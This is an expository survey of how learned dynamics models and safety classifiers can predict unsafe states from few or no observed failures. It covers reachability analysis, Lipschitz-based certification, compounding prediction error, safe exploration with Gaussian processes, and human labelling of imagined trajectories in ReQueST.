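# Predicting unsafe states with a learned dynamics model when few unsafe states have been observed

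## The problem: foreseeing danger without having experienced it

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state of an environment, or the next observation of it, from the current one and an action. Engineers train these models on recordings of robots, vehicles or simulated characters, then use them to predict the result of an action before it is taken. This can improve safety, because a system that can predict a collision can choose a different action. But recordings of accidents are scarce because operators try to prevent them, so the model may have to help recognise dangerous states from a few examples or none.

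Many authors call dynamics models "world models", though that term is broader. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats dynamics models as one particularly important class of world model. In work on safety, the two terms mean much the same thing. For example, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, includes predicting an action's consequences in its definition of a world model.

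### An agent on a platform

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a simulated arena for *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, an experiment in which people labelled imagined events. The arena is flat and has no walls. An agent moves around it collecting apples and falls if it crosses the edge.

The state is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, how fast it moves and which apples remain. The agent may not have access to the full state. In the simulated arena, it receives only an observation, which is a small colour picture of the view ahead. An action is what the agent does next, such as stepping forward or turning left, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The environment's true dynamics are a function $f$ that maps the state and action at time $t$ to the next state,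 $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A dynamics model is a learned approximation of $f$. A safety label indicates whether a state is unsafe. It can come from a person, a written rule or a simulator. On the platform, the rule is easy to write because the only unsafe state is having fallen.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. Suppose it gains one point for an apple and loses one for falling off the edge. Until its first fall, its data contain no deductions, so nothing in them distinguishes a step over the edge from a step across the floor. One fall is not enough either, because the agent has to connect the penalty with the steps that led to it, and then generalize to other parts of the edge and other angles of approach. A standard agent in the arena of Rahtz and colleagues fell more than 900 times,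 at best, before it learned to stay on.

An agent in a computer game can learn to avoid danger by running into it, without doing any real harm. A self-driving car that learned the same way would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts, as Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) put it in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) separate methods that are safe only after training from methods that are also safe during it. Many useful methods are of the first kind.

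The agent does not have to make all the mistakes itself. *SAFER* (2026), a driving system, uses partially trained agents and scripted disturbances to cause failures in simulation, while an expert records what the driver should have done at each state. This approach still requires failures and a simulator good enough to produce them.

To train a dynamics model, a person who already knows how to walk around the platform records a few hours of careful movement, and the model learns from the recordings how the view changes with each action. The system can then use the model to generate imagined trajectories, which are sequences of predicted states, without acting in the environment. It proposes many sequences of actions, rejects those whose imagined trajectories end in a fall, carries out the first few steps of the best remaining one, and plans again. The main argument for this approach, given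 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), is that engineers often know in advance which states count as violations, and a model lets a system use that knowledge before the first violation occurs.

Predicting danger without having experienced it requires the model to be right about places where it has little or no data. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which aims to train without any violations, explicitly relies on the dynamics model's extrapolation and calibration. Calibration here means that the model outputs a region of possible next states that always contains the true next state.

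### Two predictions that can fail separately

To foresee a fall, a system has to predict which state will follow an action and judge whether that state is unsafe. Systems often use separate components for these two problems. For instance, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model that learns from observations and actions, and a classifier that learns from examples marked safe or unsafe. The classifier takes as input the world model's latent state, the compressed internal description of an observation that the model uses for prediction.

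Suppose the people who made the platform recordings were careful and never crossed the edge, so every recorded step forward leads to more floor. The dynamics model may then predict that the floor continues past the edge, or that the agent stops there as it would at a wall. In either case, the classifier never receives a picture of a fall, which it would have correctly marked as unsafe, so the system accepts the step and the agent falls. This is a missed hazard, an unsafe case accepted as safe, and the error is entirely in the dynamics model.

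Now suppose the dynamics model correctly predicts that, as the agent falls, the floor slides out of view and sky fills the picture. In the labelled examples, all the pictures full of sky came from an agent standing safely near the edge and looking out, so the classifier marks the predicted picture as safe. The system needs better labels rather than more recordings of movement, because the prediction was already correct.

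Two errors can also cancel out. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent will stop at the edge, and the classifier wrongly marks standing at the edge as a fall, the system correctly rejects the step. Anyone who counted only accepted and rejected actions would miss both errors. Wang and colleagues separate the two stages in their survey for similar reasons, and note that "a calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost".

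The faults are hard to tell apart in a working system. Rahtz and colleagues used a learned score instead of a yes-or-no label, and they suspected that most of the score's mistakes came from poor images produced by the dynamics model. They also told the people scoring the videos to enter zero, a neutral value, whenever a video was too blurred to follow. If the dynamics model blurred a fall, the training data could therefore have recorded it as harmless.

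### Unsafe, unrecoverable and near-unsafe states

An unsafe state is one that itself counts as a failure, which here means that the agent has fallen. A state is unrecoverable if the agent has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. For example, the agent might be sliding straight towards the edge of a slippery platform at $v = 2$ m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most $b = 1$ m/s². It needs $v^2/2b = 2$ metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the edge and cannot steer, it will fall whatever it does, so its state is already unrecoverable while it is still on solid floor.

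Thomas and colleagues call a state "irrecoverable" if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not hit a pedestrian but can no longer brake in time. They assume that an engineer can list the violations, but they do not assume that the engineer can list the irrecoverable states, because that would require knowledge of the dynamics. Nakamura and colleagues use "failure set" for the failures themselves and "unsafe set" for states from which failure is inevitable, such as when a robot has yanked up an open bag of sweets but none have landed on the table yet.

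The mathematics of reachability, on which Nakamura and colleagues build, shows how the two predictions combine:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin, negative when $s$ is a failure, and $V(s)$ is the worst margin the agent will meet from $s$ onwards if it acts as well as it can. A state with a positive margin and a negative $V$ is unrecoverable. A person therefore has to label only the falls, and the calculation works backwards from them to find the unrecoverable states. Errors in the learned dynamics can make the result wrong even when every label is correct. If the model overestimates the braking force by a factor of two, it predicts a stopping distance of 1 metre instead of 2 and classifies the state at 1.5 metres as recoverable.

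For the sliding agent, predicting two seconds ahead is enough, because that is how long it takes to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that some such limit on the prediction horizon exists for every irrecoverable state, and they prefer to keep it short. Over long horizons, the model uses its own imperfect predictions as inputs, so errors compound.

A near-unsafe state is a safe state close to an unsafe one, such as standing one step from a cliff edge, where the agent can still recognise the danger and avoid it. These states are valuable because people can visit and record them without an accident. Rahtz and colleagues asked for the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and Kazantzidis and colleagues propose that, for a real cliff, "close to the cliff" should itself count as unsafe. This causes some false alarms, in which the system rejects safe cases as unsafe.

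Some hazards have no border region between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state can become unsafe almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises. A plastic cup falls much as a porcelain one does but doesn't shatter, so the practice runs would include drops but no breakage.

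### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states, actions and outcomes that matter when the system is used. The phrase "few unsafe states" is ambiguous because unsafe states can be missing from the dynamics model's training data, from the labelled examples, or from the tests.

The labels can cover many more unsafe states than the dynamics data. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that searches for imagined trajectories with the lowest predicted reward and shows them to a person for labelling, in order to collect more unsafe examples. A system using a method like this could train on hundreds of labelled falls even if no agent had ever fallen. In one version of their experiment, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with an unsafe state from the dynamics data, and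 people still labelled imagined approaches to the edge.

However, a simulated fall is only as accurate as the model that generated it. Kazantzidis and colleagues have a user deliberately steer into unsafe states inside the learned simulator, but they also recommend that the dynamics data include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence that a model can predict failures with less such data. After fine-tuning on successful robot demonstrations alone, its world model produced realistic failures in which the robot stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. Those failures consist of fairly ordinary movements, though, whereas a breaking cup involves physics that no successful demonstration contains.

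A test set with few unsafe states can make a poor classifier look accurate. If five of 1,000 platform states in a test are falls, a classifier that marks every state safe scores 99.5 per cent but misses every fall. The unsafe test cases also have to be real or come from a trusted simulator, because falls generated by the dynamics model would share any errors it has.

### A new stretch of edge and a new kind of hazard

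Interpolation is prediction between observed examples, and extrapolation is prediction outside the range or kinds observed. Many people think neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this view against a strict geometric definition, under which a new point counts as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, new points tend to fall inside the hull only when the dataset has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, which is roughly 11 trillion at $d = 100$. One picture in the simulated arena consists of 20,736 numbers, so by this definition practically every new view of the platform is extrapolation, including a view of a spot the agent passed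 a moment ago.

A definition of interpolation that classifies nearly every case the same way cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) contrasts this definition with the proposal that natural data vary in far fewer ways than their raw dimensions suggest, and that interpolation should mean staying within that variation. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that networks are likely to be poor at going beyond the variation in their data. The second definition is the useful one for safety.

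Suppose the recordings show the agent near the north, east and west edges but never near the south. Every distance, speed and angle that matters at the southern edge has still occurred elsewhere. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a model that has learned the right mechanism will generalize to a new combination of state and action if each input that matters to the prediction stays within the training range. However, a model can fit the recordings without learning that mechanism. It may instead associate danger with something that only the other three edges share, such as the colour of the background.

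Suppose a floor panel looks like the rest of the floor but gives way under the agent's weight, and the recordings contain no evidence of this. The label "fallen means unsafe" still applies, but the dynamics model has no basis for predicting the fall. With other hazards, the gap is in the labels. In a second arena built by Rahtz and colleagues, the agent must not touch certain red blocks. A model might predict the contact accurately, but a classifier trained only on falls would have no basis for labelling the contact unsafe. Outside the training range, the data alone generally do not determine the answer, so it also depends on some assumption about how the world is structured.

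Whether a dynamics model can replace experience of danger thus depends on three questions. Do safety labels generalise to unvisited states that the model predicts correctly? What coverage of unsafe states does a system need in its dynamics data, labels and tests before deployment? When generalisation fails, is the error in the predicted future or in the judgement of whether that future is safe?

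## Theory: when observed states say anything about unvisited ones

### Two arenas with identical recordings

The platform with a weak floor panel and one that is solid everywhere produce identical recordings if nobody steps on the panel. Any method that derives safety labels from those recordings therefore gives the panel the same label on both platforms. That label must be wrong on one of them, either missing the hazard on the first or raising a false alarm on the second. A larger network doesn't change this, and more recordings help only if one includes a step onto the panel. Statisticians call such environments non-identifiable from the data.

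The same argument applies to safety rules, such as the ban on touching red blocks, because examples without contact fit equally well with or without that ban.

In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023), a starting state counts as safe only if the system would stay inside the safe region for the required number of steps under every dynamics that fits both the engineer's prior knowledge and the trajectories observed so far. Without prior knowledge, no unvisited state counts as safe, because some dynamics that fit the observed trajectories would take the system from that state out of the safe region at once.

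Assumptions about the dynamics rule out some of the models that fit the observations. Suppose a system without controls follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t$, the safe region is $|x| \le 1$, and engineers know only that $a$ lies between 0 and 4. Starting at $x = 0.2$ is safe for one step, because the next state is at most 0.8. If the system moves to 0.3, then $a = 1.5$, and this one observation determines the dynamics everywhere. The engineers then know that 0.8 is unrecoverable, because it leads to 1.2, even though they have never seen the system leave the safe region. For a linear system with $n$ state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either learns the exact dynamics from at most $n$ safe one-step trajectories or proves that they cannot be learned safely.

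This is the most favourable case for a learned dynamics model, since the model labels unsafe states correctly from safe data alone. The result depends on the dynamics being linear. Engineers can disprove linearity before deployment if a second observation has a ratio other than 1.5, but they cannot confirm it from data. Even many observations near the origin with a ratio of 1.5 don't show what happens further out. For example, a spring can obey a linear law for small displacements and snap at a large one.

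### Smoothness and the certified radius

Most of the theory uses a weaker assumption, that safety changes gradually from one state to the next. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin, positive when state $s$ is safe and negative when it is a failure, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|h(s) - h(s')| \le L\, d(s, s')$$

Suppose the safety margin $h$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that its values at any two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If $h(s) = 0.6$ and $L = 2$, a state at distance $d$ from $s$ has a margin of at least $0.6 - 2d$, which is positive when $d$ is below 0.3. One measurement is therefore enough to show that every state closer than $h(s)/L = 0.3$ is safe, including unvisited ones.

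Measurements at safe states can certify in this way that nearby states are safe, but they can never certify that a state is unsafe, because states beyond the radius may be either. A system that rejects every uncertified state needs no unsafe examples, though it will raise many false alarms. It does need measured margins instead of yes-or-no labels, because a state labelled "safe" could have a margin barely above zero, so the label alone certifies no radius. This is one reason to record how close the agent came to the edge as well as whether it fell.

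Sometimes $L$ follows from geometry. If the margin is the distance to the edge of the platform, then $L = 1$, because moving one metre cannot bring the agent more than one metre closer to the edge. Data alone give only a lower bound on $L$. If two measured states are 0.1 apart and their margins differ by 0.3, $L$ is at least 3, but it may be larger because the margin may drop more steeply between measured states. If the true constant in the first example is 4 instead of 2, an unsafe state can lie 0.15 away, well inside the radius calculated with 2.

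Certifying a whole space takes many measurements. Suppose each coordinate of the state ranges over 6 units, distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, and every measured margin is 0.6. Each measurement then certifies a cube about 0.6 wide, so covering the space takes about 10 measurements per coordinate, or $10^d$ in $d$ dimensions. That is 100 for a position on a plane and a million for a six-dimensional state. Real problems need more, because margins shrink towards zero near a boundary and the certified radius shrinks with them. A world model can reduce the dimension by compressing images into latent states, but this helps only if safe and unsafe situations still map to different latent states.

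Sharp boundaries require far more measurements. If the margin falls from 0.6 to −0.6 across a strip 0.01 wide, $L$ is at least 120, and a measurement of 0.6 guarantees safety only within a radius of at most 0.005. In six dimensions, covering the space with that radius instead of 0.3 takes $60^6$ (about 47 billion) times as many measurements. If the margin jumps, no finite $L$ exists. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) and *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) both use discontinuity to illustrate why safe learning is impossible without assumptions.

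Choosing a different margin can sometimes remove the jump. For example, the height of the ground beneath the agent drops suddenly at the edge of the platform, but the distance to the edge changes gradually. Using that distance requires sensors that can detect the edge, and the agent's sensors can't detect a weak panel that looks like the rest of the floor.

### How prediction errors grow

The radius applies around states whose margins are known. To use it with imagined trajectories, a system must also know how far the predicted state can be from the true one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the dynamics model $\hat f$ makes in one step. Suppose also that, under the same action, the true dynamics $f$ increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K$ per step. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ after $k$ steps.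 Then

$$e_{k+1} \le \|\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(\hat s_k, a_k)\| + \|f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\| \le \varepsilon + K e_k$$

Each step thus adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the old error by at most $K$. Since $e_0 = 0$, repeating the inequality gives a geometric sum:

$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K^k - 1}{K - 1} \qquad (K \ne 1)$$

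Suppose the model predicts a state with a margin of 0.6, and $L$ is 2 as before. The true state is certain to be safe only while the prediction error is below 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1.1$, the bound on that error is 0.28 after 14 steps and 0.32 after 15, so the guarantee ends at step 15. Halving $\varepsilon$ extends it only until step 21. The growth factor $K$ has a larger effect. With $\varepsilon$ back at 0.01, the bound passes 0.3 at step 5 if $K = 2$, and never exceeds 0.1 if $K = 0.9$.

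*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a more general version that also covers random dynamics. It shows that $K$ can be the smaller of the environment's constant and the model's, and that no better bound is possible for deterministic linear models. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly presents limiting the model's Lipschitz constant as one way to control compounding error. However, this limit makes the model's one-step error large at a cliff, because a model that must change gradually cannot reproduce a fall that begins within a centimetre.

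The bound requires the model's error to be at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Engineers can measure the error on held-out recordings, but only at the states and actions recorded. Because the model and the environment are smooth, each measurement also limits the error at nearby states, though the limit loosens quickly with distance. If the error at a recorded state is 0.01, and the model and the environment both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the error for the same action at a state 0.1 away can be as large as $0.01 + (1.1 + 1.1) \times 0.1 = 0.23$. A single step from there could use up most of the 0.3 radius.

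Thomas and colleagues replace the single number $\varepsilon$ with a model that outputs a set of possible next states. They score each action by the worst state in the set and give failures a large penalty. They prove that the highest-scoring action is safe if its score is at least what the agent would get by receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever. The proof assumes that the set always contains the true next state. Far from the data, the set may have to be very large to contain it, so perhaps no action scores high enough for the theorem to guarantee safety. In their working algorithm, they average over several models because this worked better in experiments than taking the worst case, so the algorithm lacks the theorem's guarantee.

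### Exploring outwards from a safe start

A Gaussian process combines information from several measurements, which a separate radius around each one does not. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined mainly by a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states are related. After some measurements, it gives each state a predicted value $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small near the measurements and large far from them. If the predicted margin is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the system can use 0.6, which is two standard deviations below the prediction, as a lower bound in the radius calculation.

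Turchetta and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called SafeMDP. They assume that the agent knows where each action leads but does not know which states are safe, so their results concern the generalisation of judgement alone. The algorithm works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a starting set of safe states, each of which the agent can reach from the others without leaving the set. One state is enough if the agent can stay there.
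2. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the margin of each state in the current safe set and certifies nearby states with the radius rule.
3. It excludes any state that the agent cannot reach, or from which it cannot return through certified states.
4. Among the remaining states, it finds those where a measurement might enlarge the safe set, and sends the agent to the most uncertain one along a certified path.
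5. The agent measures the margin there, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the remaining uncertainty is small.

The return check keeps the agent out of safe states that have no safe exit. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, finds every state that anyone could certify from that starting set, up to a chosen accuracy. The method uses no unsafe examples.

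Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on terrain maps of Mars with a simulated rover that fails on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. The algorithm explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return check soon got stuck, and a version that ignored slopes crossed the rim of a crater and then attempted an unsafe move. The researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, and this tuning would be harder on terrain nobody had mapped.

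The experiment also departed from the proof. The theorem prescribes an interval of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ limits how sharply the margin can vary, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With $\gamma_t = 1$, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval extends more than 200 standard deviations each way, which is too wide to certify much as safe. Turchetta and colleagues instead set $\beta_t = 2$, or about 1.4 standard deviations, aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run.

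The method's easiest assumption to check is that the starting set is safe, because an operator can often observe that a parked rover stays safe. The assumed limit on how sharply the margin varies is much harder to check, and the same problem arises when the dynamics are unknown.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a system with partly unknown dynamics. Their example is a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The motor is too weak to stop the rod from falling once it leans past a certain angle. They start with a control policy that works only near the upright position and try to find the states from which a policy can recover.

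The method uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles a measure of energy and is zero when the rod is upright and at rest. If the function's value decreases at every step, the rod returns to that state. For each point on a grid of states, the algorithm takes the highest plausible value at the next step, given the uncertainty in the learned dynamics, and checks that it is lower than the current value by more than a margin that accounts for the states between grid points. It then certifies the largest region inside one contour of the function where every grid point passes. To learn more, it tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that will keep the system inside this region, updates the model and the policy, and repeats.

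The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay within the true region of recovery, and the pendulum had never fallen. The algorithm had therefore correctly certified states it had never visited as recoverable. It did not distinguish unsafe states from safe ones it had not certified. The method needs a grid over the state space, so the computation required grows steeply with dimension, as Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge. They also replaced the interval from their theorem with two standard deviations.

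Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, criticise this kind of substitution in SafeOpt, the controller-tuning algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues had extended, and in related algorithms. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical interval with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which removes the safety guarantee. In their simulations, the true function sometimes fell outside such intervals even in fairly easy cases. A newer formula gives valid intervals that are only slightly wider, but it requires a numerical upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how sharply the function varies relative to what is typical for the kernel.

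Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that bound from what they normally know about a machine, and they found that setting it too low led to significant safety violations. The longer study behind their paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), mentions no practically relevant case in which anyone had derived such a bound from realistic prior knowledge. Setting the bound very high makes exploration overly conservative, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out.

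There are two proposed ways around the problem. Fiedler and colleagues base safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes obtain from physics or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is similarly hard to estimate. It instead presents an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, and proves that the algorithm is safe. But functions that agree on every measurement can have very different norms, so any such proof needs a further assumption about the function. A Lipschitz constant seems easier to defend when it comes from physics, because an engineer can relate it to a top speed or a maximum force.

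### Recent guarantees and their limits

*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to reset the system between trials. Its algorithm keeps a set of all dynamics that are plausible given the data. Every plan must stay safe and end in a known safe set under all of these dynamics, and under at least one of them it must pass through a state where the model is uncertain. If the system follows the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state and measures it. If it strays far enough, the trial is still informative, because the geometric sum from the compounding-error bound implies that the model was wrong somewhere along the way. With no noise and a growth factor of 1.1, for example, a gap of more than 0.16 after ten steps means that at least one single-step error exceeded 0.01.

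They prove that, with high probability, the system stays safe throughout and finishes exploring in finite time. The proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, Lipschitz dynamics, and a starting set in which the system can remain indefinitely and move between any two states. Engineers may be able to test the starting set with a controller they already trust, but the norm bound raises the same difficulty Fiedler and colleagues describe. In tests with a six-dimensional drone model and a four-dimensional car model, the gap between the practical version of the algorithm and the best possible performance was about a tenth of the gap for the alternatives.

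The guarantee covers only policies that the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose an agent can jump across a gap to a second platform at full speed, but falls at every intermediate speed. An agent that increases its speed gradually will never discover that full speed is safe, because it would have to try the unsafe speeds first.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) covers systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The method learns the probability of each outcome and the probability that a given control keeps the system safe. It needs one control known to be safe, one known to allow a reset, and outcome probabilities that vary smoothly with the state, time and control. It also needs bounds on RKHS norms, which Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider reasonable prior knowledge. When no bound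 is available, they suggest a cautious overestimate. They are more optimistic about this than Fiedler and colleagues, and they leave open how an engineer would know that the estimate was high enough. The method does not yet cover abrupt dynamics, including the sudden changes that occur when vehicles and pedestrians interact.

An experiment by Brogat-Motte and colleagues shows how much caution during data collection can reduce the accuracy of safety predictions. A simulated object moved around a square region with strong random disturbances in one part. The researchers ran the algorithm for 1,000 rounds under several safety requirements, then compared its predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for 1,000 controls.

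| Required probability of staying safe in each trial | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very poor, since the largest possible error for a probability is 1. This does not contradict their theorem, which limits errors only for controls that the algorithm has certified. Many of the errors are probably false alarms, because the formula they use gives a safety probability near zero far from the data. The unrestricted run also covered many more controls, both safe and unsafe, so the comparison does not isolate the value of unsafe examples. It does show that a model can be reliable within the region that was explored safely but almost useless for predicting safety elsewhere.

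Zhao and colleagues list the assumptions behind many other methods that aim to be safe during training. These assumptions include full knowledge of the dynamics, an accurate digital copy of the system, and Lipschitz dynamics together with a policy already known to be safe. Each supplies information about states that the agent has not visited.

### From a nominal system to a real one

Engineers often train a safety classifier on a simplified or simulated system and then use it on a real one. In *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) call the simplified version the nominal system. A learned dynamics model can also serve as the nominal system. They count a state as safe if a given recovery controller can bring the system back to rest from it, so errors in the dynamics can produce wrong labels.

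They bound the classifier's error on the real system by adding three quantities:

$$\text{real error} \le \text{nominal error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D, D_n) + \text{label disagreement}$$

The nominal error is the share of states from the nominal system that the classifier gets wrong. The distance $d(D, D_n)$ compares the states $D$ that the real system visits with the states $D_n$ in the training data. It is large if two classifiers of the kind in use could disagree often on one set of states and rarely on the other. The label disagreement is the share of states that are safe in one system and unsafe in the other. The bound is the sum of the nominal error, half the distance and the label disagreement. If these are 2, 5 and 3 per cent, the classifier is wrong on at most 10 per cent of the states that the real system visits.

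That figure is an average over all visited states, so it can hide missed hazards when unsafe states are rare, as can the accuracy score in the platform test. Zhou and colleagues consider missed hazards separately from false alarms, which only make the system more cautious.

The distinction affects how Zhou and colleagues choose training data. States from simulated trajectories resemble those that the real system will visit, which reduces the distance term. States spread evenly across the space are less like the visited ones, but a larger proportion of them are unsafe, so the classifier tends to reject unfamiliar states. Zhou and colleagues therefore mix the two, and recommend a larger share of evenly spread states when failures would be more serious.

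Before deployment, engineers can measure the nominal error on fresh simulated examples. They can also estimate the distance between the two sets of states from unlabelled recordings of careful operation, but the estimate applies only to the policy that produced the recordings. Conformal methods, which set error limits using a held-out sample, are similarly limited because they usually assume that the sample resembles the cases seen in deployment. Label disagreement is the hardest to measure, and more data from the nominal system cannot reduce it. If the nominal system wrongly labels a state as safe, testing that label directly means letting the real system fail in that state.

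## Experiments in which people label imagined trajectories

People can often recognise danger from a picture. If a dynamics model can generate a believable picture of an agent at the edge of the platform, someone can label it without any agent going near the edge. Reddy and colleagues used this idea in ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which they introduced in 2019 and tested with simulated users. Rahtz and colleagues then used ReQueST for their platform experiments, in which real people recorded the movements and scored the results. In both cases a user supplies the judgement missing from the recordings, but the model that generates the pictures is still trained on those recordings.

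### How ReQueST chooses what to show

ReQueST trains a dynamics model and a reward model, which predicts how the user would score each step. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a generator of plausible starting states and a dynamics model on recordings, such as random movements or safe demonstrations.
2. The algorithm searches for an imagined trajectory that would be informative to label.
3. The user labels each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
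4. An ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same labels, learns to predict the label of any step. Each label has a fixed reward, so the ensemble's averaged probabilities give a predicted reward.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
6. The agent starts work in the real environment, where it uses the dynamics model to imagine the results of possible actions and the reward model to choose among them.

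The search in step 2 looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau), \qquad \log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how informative a label would be, $\log p(\tau)$ measures how realistic the trajectory is under the generator and the dynamics model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. Suppose one candidate has $J = 2$ and $\log p = -50$, while a less informative but more realistic one has $J = 1$ and $\log p = -3$. With $\lambda = 0$ the algorithm shows the user the first candidate, and with any $\lambda$ above about 0.02 it shows the second.

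ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The first favours trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees. If two of four networks give a step a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10 per cent, a label will show which pair is wrong. If all four give it 50 per cent, the average is the same but they do not disagree. The second version favours high predicted reward, so that the user labels behaviour the reward model may be overrating. The third favours low predicted reward, so that the training data include likely hazards. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any the user has labelled so far.

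The weight $\lambda$ can change what these searches find. On the project page for ReQueST, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show examples from Car Racing, a video game in which the player drives around a track seen from above. The search for novelty produces a car standing still when realism has more weight, and sends the car to the white void beyond the edge of the map when realism has less. A label for the void may be informative but is of little use if the car never goes there.

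### A trap on a map

Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe an experiment in which an agent moves around a square map with a goal region near the bottom left and a trap near the top right. The agent starts in the bottom left corner during training but in the top right during testing, when it has to get around the trap to reach the goal. Methods that learn from an agent's own movements do badly because, during training, the agent soon finds the nearby goal and has no reason to visit the far corner.

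Leike and Reddy report that agents trained with the comparison methods crashed in 70 to 90 per cent of test runs and never reached the goal, however many labels they had. ReQueST's agent also crashed in about 90 per cent of runs when it had few labels, but with enough labels its reward model identified the trap well enough for the agent to avoid it every time. The agent then reached the goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of runs, and in the rest it avoided the trap but did not reach the goal.

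As a sanity check, Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, so the algorithm could place queries anywhere, including inside the trap, where the simulated user labelled them as unsafe. Each query was also only one step long, according to *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which reimplemented ReQueST for comparison. With no weight on realism, the dynamics model had no influence on which steps the user saw. The reward model only had to interpolate between labelled points in and around the trap, rather than infer the trap's location from examples elsewhere on the map. The test therefore shows that a reward model can learn about a region that no agent has visited if someone can describe that region to the user and get it labelled.

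A test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had a similar limitation. The generator had trained on images of all the digits, so it could produce any digit the reward model would later have to classify. By contrast, a dynamics model may have to predict falls when its training recordings contain none.

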